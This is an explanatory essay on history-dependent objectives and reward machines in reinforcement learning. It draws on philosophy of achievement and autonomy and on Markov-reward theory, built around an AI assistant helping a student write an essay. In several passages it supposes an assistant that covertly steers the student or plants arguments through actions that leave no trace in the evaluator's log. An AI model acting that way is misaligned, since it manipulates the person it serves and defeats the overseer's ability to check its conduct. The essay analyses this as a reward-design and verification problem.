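# History-Dependent Objectives and the Verification of Causal Authorship

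## Goods that depend on how they came about

An AI system's objective is the rule that scores what the system does. Designers train the system, or let it search, until its behaviour scores well. Many objectives score only results, such as whether a program passes its tests or a player wins the game. A history-dependent objective also scores how the result came about. The case for using one is that some goods owe part of their worth to their origin. Finishing a marathon is worth something to the runner because the runner ran it, and a career is worth something to a person for a similar reason if they chose and built it. If an AI system simply delivered the finished thing, that part of its worth would be missing. Whether a history-dependent objective can protect such goods depends on whether the person or program that assigns the score can tell who did what, and the AI system may be able to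 help without anyone noticing.

A student hands in an essay on the causes of the First World War, which either she or an AI assistant could have written, word for word the same. A reader learns as much from the essay in either case, and a grader who sees only the file has to give it the same mark. The student probably learned less if the assistant wrote it, but an examiner could find that out by questioning her a week later. If the assistant also tutors her until she knows everything that the writing would have taught her, she has both the essay and the knowledge, but she still did not write the essay. She lacks an accomplishment she could have taken pride in, and no one could discover this from the file or a test of her knowledge.

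The missing thing is *authorship*. A person has authorship of an outcome when they cause it in the way that gives it its special value for them. Authorship depends on the essay's *causal provenance*, the facts about what caused it and how.

### Achievement and the result machine

A reviewer of Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews draws the same contrast with a dissertation. Having written one has a value that a person would not get by acquiring the same knowledge from a magic pill. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes the book's theory that an achievement is a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product itself can be worthless. Being on top of Mount Everest has no value in itself, but someone who climbs there has achieved a great deal, while someone who gets there by helicopter has achieved hardly anything.

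The competence requirement is meant to exclude people who reach a goal while hopelessly confused about what they are doing. Bradford considers a different test, which requires a process that would reliably have produced the product in similar circumstances. She rejects it because real achievements often involve luck, and her example is the development of penicillin.

In the reviewer's wording, the process must competently *cause* the product. Suppose the student drafts for three weeks with skill and great effort, and the assistant swaps in its own version the night before the deadline. The student's work was difficult and competent, and the final essay is good, but the work did not produce the essay. An objective that rewarded the assistant for "student works hard" and "essay is good" would still give it full reward in this case.

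Difficulty is the more doubtful part of the theory. Bradford traces the value of achievement to the exercise of reason and of the will, which effort calls on. The reviewer's counterexample is a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, without straining. Bradford could reply that most writers would find the poems difficult to write, but that hardly helps if the value is supposed to come from an actual exercise of will. The objection seems good, but it doesn't affect the causal part of the theory, since nobody doubts that the poems are the poet's own. An objective based on effort would therefore rely on the weaker part of the theory, and it would also reward an assistant for putting obstacles in the student's way.

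Robert Nozick had imagined a general-purpose version of the essay-writing assistant decades earlier. *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), begins with a device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. He thinks most of us would refuse to plug in for life, so something besides experience matters to us. Perhaps we want to be a certain sort of person, but a "transformation machine" could make us one. Or perhaps we want to make a difference in the world, and for that he offers the "result machine", which "produces in the world any result you would produce".

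The result machine produces a real result, the same one the person would have brought about. The most disturbing thing about all these machines, for Nozick, is "their living of our lives for us". He gives the result machine a single sentence and hardly argues the point, relying instead on the reader's own reluctance to use it. But plenty of people would let it do their tax returns and feel they had lost nothing, so the example supports only a limited claim, that for *some* results a person wants to be the one who produces them.

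### Historical and end-state principles

Nozick also supplied the standard terms for this difference, in an argument about property. In *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of the same book, Nozick (1974) calls a principle of justice *historical* if it makes the justice of a distribution depend on how the distribution came about. An *end-state* principle makes it depend only on who has what.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* shows how much a list of incomes can leave out. Three people, A, B and C, might have incomes of 4, 22 and 13, or of 12, 10 and 9, or of 20, 8 and 8. Someone who wants the largest total picks the first distribution, and someone who wants equality picks the second. But nobody could tell from the incomes how the three people treat one another. In the first distribution, A is B's slave and C is the overseer. In the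 second, B and C still exploit A in a slavery-like way for one week each month. A is free only in the third.

Two more of Nozick's points apply to the essay. He notes that a thief is not entitled to keep stolen goods just because his victims could have given them to him as presents. Similarly, the student is not the essay's author just because she *could* have written it. Nozick also counts a principle as end-state if it gives someone more now because they had less before, since it still uses only a series of lists of who has what at each moment.

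Not every judgement of worth is historical, and the encyclopedia entry gives a good counterexample to Nozick's theory of the state. Suppose a violent gang seizes a state apparatus that others built by murder and plunder. The gang's members then have a change of heart and use it only to protect people's rights. Our judgement of that state should surely depend mainly on how it behaves now. So we have to argue case by case whether a good is historical.

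The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, concludes that maximizing behaviour can accommodate preferences that depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing, although the regularities that standard models of rational choice assume then need significant changes. This matters for AI systems that work by maximizing a score, because it implies that maximizing is compatible with caring about history. Sen's approach is to describe outcomes more fully. A *culmination outcome* is the final result alone, and a *comprehensive outcome* includes the actions and processes that led to it. Qizilbash (2021), in *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, quotes Sen's illustration of a presidential candidate who wants not just to win the election but "to win it fairly", which is a comprehensive outcome. Another of Sen's cases compares a person who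 is fasting with one who is starving for want of any choice, though their bodies may be in the same condition.

A history-dependent objective follows Sen's recommendation by giving the system a comprehensive outcome to maximize. But including "fairly" in the description of an outcome does not show whether the candidate won fairly.

### The psychological twins

An assistant can undermine a student's authorship without writing any of her essay, by changing what she wants to argue. This also affects the other good mentioned at the start, a life that a person has steered, which philosophers discuss as autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. It is hard to say what makes a motive one's own. A popular answer is that the person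 endorses it on reflection, or that it fits with everything else she wants. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, objects that a manipulator could produce both the endorsement and the fit, and could keep doing so over an entire life.

Christman's alternative is a test of how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

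- she did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention;
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance;
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Even on a historical account, the past is only part of what matters. The test's opening condition depends on what *would* have happened if she had attended, as well as on what did happen. Mele points out that the test requires rationality only in past reflection, actual or hypothetical, so someone who reflected well years ago and has since become irrational could still pass. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he would want to require some present rationality too.

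*Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, by Cyr, retells a thought experiment of Mele's that isolates the role of the past. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought over for years. The dean would like Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase whatever competes with it. Beth is now Ann's psychological twin in every respect that matters here. That evening Beth stays late to review a manuscript, which she would never have done before.

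Cyr is interested in moral responsibility, and Beth does not seem responsible for staying late in the way Ann would be. Beth also seems to lack Ann's autonomy, because her new working life looks like the dean's rather than her own. If these reactions are right, even a thorough examination of Beth's present mind could not reveal what is wrong.

Some philosophers reject the reaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a survey of theories of free will, explains the disagreement with everyday properties. Weight and shape are snapshot properties, because a thing has them at a moment regardless of its past. Being a sunburn is a historical property, because only the sun can cause one, and so is being a genuine dollar bill. Harry Frankfurt treats responsibility as a snapshot property. He holds that if a person acts wholeheartedly on desires that fit together with the rest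 of his psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele (2025) quotes this line in *Moral Responsibility* as an example of the view he opposes. Frankfurt's reason is that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he sees no relevant difference between natural forces and a manipulator's designs.

Cyr sharpens this argument. At the start of their lives as responsible agents, people act from characters they did not help to form. If they can be responsible anyway, and if they do not differ from Beth in any relevant way, then Beth can be responsible too. Cyr holds that a bad history lowers a person's responsibility but never removes it. Mele still thinks that history can remove it, but on his view responsibility requires only the *absence* of a certain kind of past, roughly one in which manipulators have just overwritten values that the agent was responsible for having.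 He requires no more than this because imaginary beings who come into existence as adults might, if such beings are possible, be responsible for their first act.

This dispute is unresolved, but it has limited bearing on the essay. Frankfurt and Mele disagree about whether the history of a person's motives matters, and Frankfurt could agree that an essay the assistant typed is not the student's. Authorship of a product is therefore less contested than authorship of one's own values. The disagreement matters more when the assistant influences the student herself but leaves her to write the text. Cyr's idea of degrees is useful there, because most real help with an essay leaves the student partly its author.

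### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system uses numerical scores to improve its behaviour by trial and error. Six terms from the field recur throughout.

- A *state* is the whole situation at one moment, here including the text in the file and what the student knows and intends. Notation: sₜ is the state at step t.
- An *action* is what the system does at a step, and doing nothing counts. Notation: aₜ is the action at step t.
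- A *history*, or trajectory, is the full sequence of states and actions that led to an outcome, whether or not anyone recorded it. Notation: h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ).
- A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in every situation, including situations that never arise. Notation: π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h.
- A *reward* is the number the system receives at one step, which in the usual set-up depends only on the current state and action. Notation: rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ).
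- The *return* is the total that the system tries to make as large as possible. It usually gives later rewards less weight, by means of a factor γ between 0 and 1. Notation: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the essay example, the actions a₀, a₁ and so on are the assistant's. The student's reading, thinking and typing enter the history through the states they change.

### The student, the assistant and the evaluator

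The student writes her essay over two weeks in an online editor with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant is the *optimizer*, the system that chooses its actions to score well on the objective. It can help openly, by answering her questions in a chat window or commenting on a paragraph when she asks. It can also help covertly, for example by reordering her search results so that a ready-made argument comes up first, or by rewording a sentence between saved drafts. At the end an *evaluator*, a teacher or a program, scores the assistant using a *log*, which is the part of the history that the evaluator can see, such as the chat messages, the saved drafts and the finished essay. A *hidden intervention* is an action that affects the student or the essay but leaves no trace in the log.

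The evaluator wants to give a high score only if the essay is good and the student wrote it. Can an objective state that the student wrote it, and can the evaluator check this? A condition can be easy to state but much harder to check, as with a genuine dollar bill. A bill is genuine if the government's own process produced it, but a perfect counterfeit would still pass every inspection.

To state the condition, a designer has to divide all possible histories into those in which the student is the author and those in which she is not. Some histories will be hard to classify. The student surely remains the author if the assistant corrects a spelling mistake, but perhaps not if it talks her into a thesis. Once the designer has drawn the line somewhere, he or she can try to write it down, for instance as a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which relevant events have occurred.

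Checking how a good came about is a separate problem, because the evaluator has only the log, not the full history. Suppose the student finds her central argument alone in one history, while in another the assistant steers her to it through search results, which the log does not cover. The two logs can then be identical, so any score computed from the log must be the same for both. If steering her is also the quicker way to a good essay, an assistant that maximizes its score has an incentive to steer her.

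## What a reward on the present state cannot express

A direct way to protect authorship is to score the whole history. If the teacher wants a good essay that the student wrote, then the teacher wants a certain kind of history. A designer can assign each history h a utility u(h) and have the assistant maximize it. The designer then doesn't need to find evidence of authorship in the finished file.

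Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a recipe for turning such a number into a reward at every step. When step t follows history h, the reward is the change in utility that the step brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with t added at the end. When we add up these rewards without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. So any utility over histories is the total of some stream of rewards.

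However, computing r requires a complete memory of the past. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov decision process* (MDP), where the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Such a reward is called a *Markov reward*, and one that also depends on earlier states and actions is *non-Markovian*. Standard methods need Markov rewards because they calculate a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, regardless of how the system reached that state.

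A Markov reward can protect authorship to some extent. It depends on the current action, so it can penalize the assistant for typing a sentence into the essay, and a large enough penalty will stop the typing. But it can fail when the value of a later event depends on an earlier one.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward, under three possible meanings of "task".

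- *A set of acceptable policies.* The designer sorts policies into good and bad. A reward expresses the task if all the good policies earn the same expected return from the starting state and every bad policy earns less. A looser version lets the good policies differ, as long as each of them beats every bad one.
- *A partial ordering of policies.* The designer ranks some policies above others and may leave some pairs unranked. The expected returns have to respect the ranking.
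- *A partial ordering of histories.* The designer ranks histories of a fixed length, which makes it possible to care about how the system reaches a goal. The returns of the individual histories have to respect that ranking.

For each of these, Abel and colleagues proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. The theorem does not cover every environment, although *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), a later informal summary by two of them, states it as if it did. In a world with only one state, for example, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

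One of the counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. The essay can be described the same way. Suppose the student spends one week on an outline and one on a draft, and the second week starts in the same state whether or not the assistant helped in the first. The teacher thinks the student needs help once, with either the outline or the draft, but that help with both would leave her too little of the essay to do herself.

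Let a be the extra return the assistant gets for helping with the outline instead of holding back, and b the extra return for helping with the draft. Compared with never helping, the assistant gains a if it helps only with the outline, b if it helps only with the draft, and a + b if it helps with both. Both ways of helping once beat never helping only if a and b are positive, but then a + b is larger than either, so the assistant does best by helping twice. If a and b are both zero, all four policies tie. So no choice of a and b makes the two acceptable policies, which help exactly once, the only optimal ones.

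Abel and colleagues also describe an agent that should always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Its state is its position. No Markov reward expresses this task, since the right move on any square depends on the agent's earlier moves.

In another of their counterexamples, a good policy and a bad one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same history, so even a reward on the full history cannot distinguish them. Some judgements of authorship may also depend on what the agent would have done in states it never reached.

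These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the tasks were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks in such small environments are weak evidence of how often a real designer would face an inexpressible task. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. This result may matter more in practice, since it complicates designing a reward for an assistant that has to serve many students.

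### The axiom that authorship can break

Bowling and colleagues characterize the preferences that a Markov reward can capture. Their starting point is the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. They begin with preferences over histories, and over lotteries that yield different histories with given probabilities. Four of their five axioms are the classic ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

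- *Completeness:* of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence:* mixing the same third lottery into A and B, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity:* if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these four conditions have a utility u(h) whose expected value ranks all lotteries correctly. That is enough for the recipe at the start of this section, but not for a Markov reward.

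The fifth axiom is *temporal γ-indifference*. Put the same step t in front of two histories, A and B. The axiom requires the difference in value between t·A and t·B to be γ(t) times the difference between A and B, where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r such that

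u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

An early step can therefore add a fixed amount to the total and shrink the differences in value between continuations, but it can never reverse their order.

A preference about authorship can require such a reversal. Take again the case in which the student either finds her central argument alone or the assistant plants it in her search results, and suppose she ends up with the same text and beliefs either way. With a few days left, the assistant can encourage her to hand the essay in or to start again on another question. A teacher might value the four histories like this:

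| Where the argument came from | She hands the essay in | She starts again |
|---|---|---|
| She found it alone | 10 | 6 |
| The assistant planted it | 3 | 5 |

Handing in the argument is better if it is hers, but starting again is better if the assistant planted it, because she still has time to find her own. A Markov reward cannot produce both rankings, because the state and the choices are the same in both rows.

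The bottom row matters only once the assistant has planted an argument, perhaps because it was still learning. If it never plants anything, a penalty for planting and a bonus for handing in will give the right behaviour. But after it has planted an argument and received the penalty, the bonus would still lead it to encourage her to hand that argument in.

Some preferences about authorship satisfy the axiom. If planting cut the value of each continuation by 70 per cent, from 10 to 3 and from 6 to 1.8, a discount factor of 0.3 on the planting step would capture it. But the usual set-up has one constant discount factor, so it cannot do this. A special factor for planting would also scale down the value of everything that came later, including essays the student later wrote without any help.

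Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend a closely related axiom, *memorylessness*, which says that we can ignore the past when comparing futures. They find this reasonable because, in a Markov world, the present state already contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the other four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth with γ(t) allowed to be any non-negative number.

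Anyone who believes in historical goods should reject that step. A state can be enough to predict what will happen without being enough to determine its value. The student with the planted argument will get the same grade and feel the same pride as the student who found it alone, but on their view the two outcomes differ in worth.

Some objectives break other axioms. A school might want the best essays on average, provided that the assistant ghostwrites no more than 5 per cent of them. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages can violate independence and continuity. When they do, no utility over single histories represents the preference, however much of the past the designer includes.

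### Combining objectives with different time horizons

Markov rewards can also run into trouble when nobody cares about the past for its own sake. A school may want a good essay by Friday and also a student who writes well in ten years, and it may discount the future differently for each. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play pays 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so play in the future hardly counts. Work pays 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values together gives these totals:

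| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice in the same state. If it remembers nothing, it will reason the same way and play forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

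Pitis proves that no Markov combination of separate objectives works for every choice of discount factors if the combined preference must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, stay consistent over time and be indifferent wherever all the separate objectives are. A Markov combination is possible if the discount factors are equal.

The agent can solve this by storing a weight for each objective and multiplying it by that objective's own discount factor after every step. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Another day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts working.

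That makes the agent stick to its original plan, which isn't always desirable. Pitis points out that under strict consistency over time, the preferences of the first period determine everything afterwards. A student whose interests change halfway through a degree might not want her assistant to work that way.

### Adding the past to the state

The extra weights in Pitis's example are a small memory of the past. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes adding such a memory to the state as the standard solution for non-Markovian rewards.

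*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) showed how to construct the memory automatically. In one example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it. The state in which coffee has just arrived does not include whether anyone asked. The designer therefore writes the condition in a logic with operators for the past, such as "once" and "since". An algorithm then labels each state with a true statement about the past that is detailed enough to determine the reward.

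The enlarged process has the same moves and probabilities as the original and gives the same reward after every history, but the reward now depends only on the current, enlarged state. Bacchus and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the enlarged process yields an optimal policy for the original, so all the ordinary methods apply again. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, built software for developing and comparing methods of this kind. Other researchers use finite automata as the memory.

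For the essay, a single bit m is enough. It starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 if the assistant plants the argument. The designer can set the rewards for handing in and starting again to 10 and 6 when m = 0, and to 3 and 5 when m = 1. The bit splits one state into two, so each can have its own ranking of the options. A bit also works for the teacher who wants the assistant to help exactly once. If it records whether the assistant has already helped, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the first instance of help and −1 for the second.

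Adding one bit of memory at most doubles the number of states, but finer judgements of authorship require many more states. If the essay has 20 paragraphs and the designer wants to track which ones the assistant has touched, the memory has 2²⁰ possible values, just over a million, for every original state. If only the *number* of touched paragraphs matters, the memory has 21 possible values.

Bacchus and colleagues give an example in which the growth is unavoidable. If a reward depends on whether something was true exactly n steps ago, the agent has to keep a record of the last n steps, which has 2ⁿ possible values. A rule about what the student did fourteen days ago would need 16,384 values. Storing complete histories is worse, because their number grows exponentially with their length. A task with no fixed end would then need infinite memory, even for a condition that one bit could track.

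So how much of the past can a designer safely forget? Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, answers this for tasks with a fixed end, given some conditions on the preferences, such as consistency over time. Two histories can share one memory value if

- they end in the same physical state,
- any plan for the future is exactly as good after one as after the other, and
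- they remain equivalent after any further step that is the same for both.

Merging all such histories gives the smallest memory that still allows step-by-step evaluation of the preferences.

In the essay example, two histories in which the assistant corrected different commas will probably merge. A history in which the student found her argument will not merge with one in which the assistant planted it, because handing in the essay is worth 10 after the first and 3 after the second. How far the past compresses depends on what the designer cares about. If the designer thinks every suggestion affects authorship differently, hardly any histories can merge, and the memory grows with the length of the history.

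This remedy works only if someone can keep the memory up to date. Bacchus and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. The assistant knows when it has planted an argument, so it could update the bit correctly, but the evaluator would have to infer its value from the log.

### Does a utility over histories rule anything out?

A utility over histories is so flexible that it may seem to have no content. This objection comes from a debate about *coherence arguments*, which aim to show that anyone who departs from expected-utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some people concluded from this that advanced AI systems will behave as if they pursued goals.

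Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximizes the expected value of some utility function. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which all the actions are ones the policy would take, and 0 to every other history. The policy always receives a utility of 1, the maximum. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* disputes Shah's conclusion but accepts this observation, and illustrates it with a creature that just twitches.

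The same construction works for an assistant that ghostwrites every essay, so we can't tell whether an assistant respects authorship just from knowing that it maximizes *some* utility over histories.

I think this is right, but it is about utility functions over histories in general, and a designer has to choose a particular one.

Abel and Ho treat rewards as the syntax of a goal and the preferences over behaviour that the rewards stand for as its semantics. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank all behaviour in the same way. Even when rewards can express a goal, a particular reward function can misstate it.

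Similarly, the content of a history-based objective lies in which histories it assigns different values and which it assigns the same value. In the table of four histories, the values differ between found and planted arguments but don't change when commas are corrected. An assistant that plants arguments scores badly, so the objective does rule out some behavior.

A simple memory is not enough to give content to an objective, since one bit could also record whether the twitching creature has ever stopped twitching. The designer has to draw the distinction before seeing what the assistant does, and for reasons that have to do with the student.

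The objection does hold against a designer who keeps changing the rule after the assistant has acted. Suppose the assistant plants an argument, and the designer then makes an exception for arguments that the student would have found by Thursday anyway. With enough such exceptions, any assistant could earn the maximum reward. The objection also limits what a teacher can learn by watching an assistant, because good conduct so far is consistent with an objective that protects authorship and with countless others that would permit ghostwriting next week.

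## Reward machines: writing a condition on the past as an automaton

A designer who has decided which histories deserve a reward can write that decision down as a *reward machine*, a kind of finite automaton. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define it in *Reward Machines*, it has five parts:

- *A finite set of machine states, U.* Each state stands for something worth remembering about the past.
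- *A start state, u₀.*
- *A set of terminal states, F.* Reaching one ends the task. The set can be empty, for tasks that never end.
- *A transition function, δᵤ.* It takes the current machine state and the set of events that have just occurred, and gives the next machine state.
- *A reward function, δᵣ.* It gives each machine state its own Markov reward. In a *simple* reward machine, the reward is just a number that depends on the machine state and the latest events.

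The machine also needs a *labelling function* L, the detector that tells it which events have just occurred. If action a takes the environment from state s to state s′ while the machine is in state u, then

σ = L(s, a, s′), u′ = δᵤ(u, σ), r = δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′)

Here σ is the set of events, u′ is the next machine state and r is the reward.

In the main example of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot moves around an office grid and has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot reaches a coffee machine. If the robot then reaches the office, the task ends with a reward of 1. If it steps on a decoration, the task ends with a reward of 0. The reward for reaching the office can therefore be 1 or 0, depending on where the robot went before.

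### A machine for the essay

In the essay example, the events are "student drafts", "assistant supplies text" and "essay handed in". Suppose the teacher is happy for the assistant to add text to a draft the student has already written, but doesn't want the student to start from the assistant's text. Three machine states and a terminal state are enough to express this condition.

| Machine state | Student drafts | Assistant supplies text | Essay handed in |
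|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no text yet | go to u₁ | go to u₂ | end, pay 0 |
| u₁: the student drafted first | stay | stay | end, pay 1 |
| u₂: the assistant supplied text first | stay | stay | end, pay 0 |

If the events occur in the order draft, assistant, hand-in, the machine moves from u₀ to u₁, stays there, and outputs a reward of 1. If the order is assistant, draft, hand-in, it moves to u₂ and outputs a reward of 0. The final text can be identical in both cases. Because δᵤ takes a set of events as input, the designer also has to decide which state follows u₀ when the student and the assistant both add text in the same step. A cautious designer would choose u₂.

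This machine still gives a reward of 1 if the assistant swaps in its own version the night before the deadline, because the student drafted first. To correct this, the designer could add a fourth event, "assistant replaces most of the draft", that moves the machine from u₁ to u₂. This adds one column to the table, but someone now has to detect a fourth kind of event.

### Learning with a reward machine

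The machine state serves as the added memory that makes the reward Markov again, so a learner can treat each pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state as a single state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use Q-learning as their baseline. The learner keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return it can get by taking action a in the pair (s, u). After each step it moves this estimate some way towards

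r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. For the essay, this means learning over three times as many states as before.

Their main improvement is to use every experience several times. Because the learner has access to the machine's rules, and the machine state does not affect how the environment changes, it can calculate after each step what the reward and next machine state would have been from every other machine state. It then learns from all these cases. Suppose the student hands in her essay while the machine is in u₂, and the assistant gets a reward of 0. The assistant also records that the same step would have given a reward of 1 in u₁. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM). The counterfactuals cover only the machine's states and rewards, and the method does not estimate what the student would have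 done if the past had been different.

They prove that CRM with Q-learning finds an optimal policy in the long run, if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and stores its estimates in a table. They also test a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, plus a higher-level policy that chooses among them. This method often learns faster at first, but it is short-sighted. For example, it heads for the nearest coffee machine even when one further away is on a better route to the office.

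Toro Icarte and colleagues compared both methods with the baseline, which learns on pairs but uses each experience once.

- *Office grid.* The learner had to master four delivery and patrol tasks, in 60 independent runs. CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally and was far ahead of the baseline. The hierarchical method led early on but settled on worse policies.
- *Crafting grid.* This was a world resembling the game Minecraft, with ten tasks such as making a bridge from wood and iron. On ten random maps with six runs each, the baseline fell even further behind.
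- *Water world.* The learner steered a ball so that it touched moving balls of different colours in the right order. CRM found the best policies here too, over ten maps with two runs each.
- *Running robot.* A simulated robot with six joints had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as often as it could. Over 20 runs, CRM averaged nine laps by the end of training and the hierarchical method about six. The baseline was no better than random behaviour even after 30 million steps.

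The hierarchical robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot, whereas the CRM robot learned to brake before turning. In a second task, reaching a distant point by way of several markers, the hierarchical method did best and CRM was unreliable. CRM helps only if what happens in one machine state is informative about another. It also needs more computation because it makes one update per machine state at every step.

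These are good results on learning speed. But in all four environments the simulator identified the events without error, so the results don't show how well a reward machine works when someone has to find out what happened.

### What a finite machine can remember

A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can also distinguish histories that match different *regular expressions*, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. "The assistant helped exactly once" can be written as such a pattern, and so can the condition for the essay. The essay pattern is any number of steps without new text, then a draft by the student, then any sequence of steps, then the hand-in.

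No reward machine can count without limit. Suppose the teacher wants to give a reward of 1 exactly when the student made more edits than the assistant, and consider a machine with k states. The student can begin with any number of edits from 0 to k. These are k + 1 different beginnings, so at least two of them, with i and j edits (i < j), leave the machine in the same state. Now let the assistant make i edits in both cases. The student is ahead in one case and tied in the other, but the machine is still in the same state in both. If the final text is also the same, the machine must give the same reward, which is wrong in one of the two cases.

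A reward machine can track the difference between the two sides' edit counts if the number of edits is limited. If each side can make at most 500 edits, the difference has 1,001 possible values, and a machine with one state for each value is enough. Most real tasks have some such limit, so the machine can usually be built, though it may be large.

### Random rewards, clocks, and machines built from language

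Researchers have extended reward machines in several ways, including by allowing random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), the longer version of a 2022 conference paper, gives the example of an agent that has to find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, then bring it to a market where prices fluctuate. An ordinary reward machine has to assign a fixed reward to each metal. In a stochastic one, each transition has a probability distribution, and the agent's reward is drawn from it.

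This matters most when the agent has to infer the machine from the rewards it receives. When rewards were noisy, earlier methods either found no machine that fitted them or built a huge one that fitted the noise as well. Corazza and colleagues look for the smallest machine that fits, given a known bound on how far a reward can differ from its average. This could help when an assistant's reward depends on marks from a slightly inconsistent teacher. It would not help if the teacher were mistaken about who wrote the draft, because the method assumes the events are recorded correctly.

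Reward machines can also track time. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to the machine and lets the agent choose how long to wait before each action. In one example, a taxi has to pick up its passenger before a deadline but gets more reward if it drives slowly. In a smaller example, two histories with the same moves in the same order get rewards of about 6.4 and 5.1, because in one of them the agent waits in a place where waiting reduces the reward more. A teacher could use a clock to require that the student work on her draft for two days before the assistant adds any text. The clock only has to count up to the largest number in the rules, because the rules treat all higher values alike.

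The most recent extension, *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), automates much of the designer's work. A language model reads a description of a task, lists the relevant events and writes the machine. A model that can interpret images then serves as the labelling function. In tests of the writing step on 12 tasks, with ten runs each, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to an expert's and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 were correct.

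The main experiments used the experts' machines and had the model label the images. The trained agents succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of attempts in a simple grid world, 53 to 98 per cent with a simulated robot arm, and 56 to 93 per cent when collecting objects in a 3D world. Agents did worse on all 12 tasks when the model instead judged progress or success on the whole task directly. So turning a stated condition into a reward machine now looks fairly easy, at least for short tasks, but recognizing the events is harder.

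### Detecting that the student did it

Whether "the robot reached the coffee machine" is true depends only on where the robot is, which can be checked with a camera. But "the student drafts" is a claim about where some words came from, so it is the same kind of causal claim as "the student wrote the essay". The reward machine breaks one large judgement about authorship into several smaller ones and leaves those to the labelling function.

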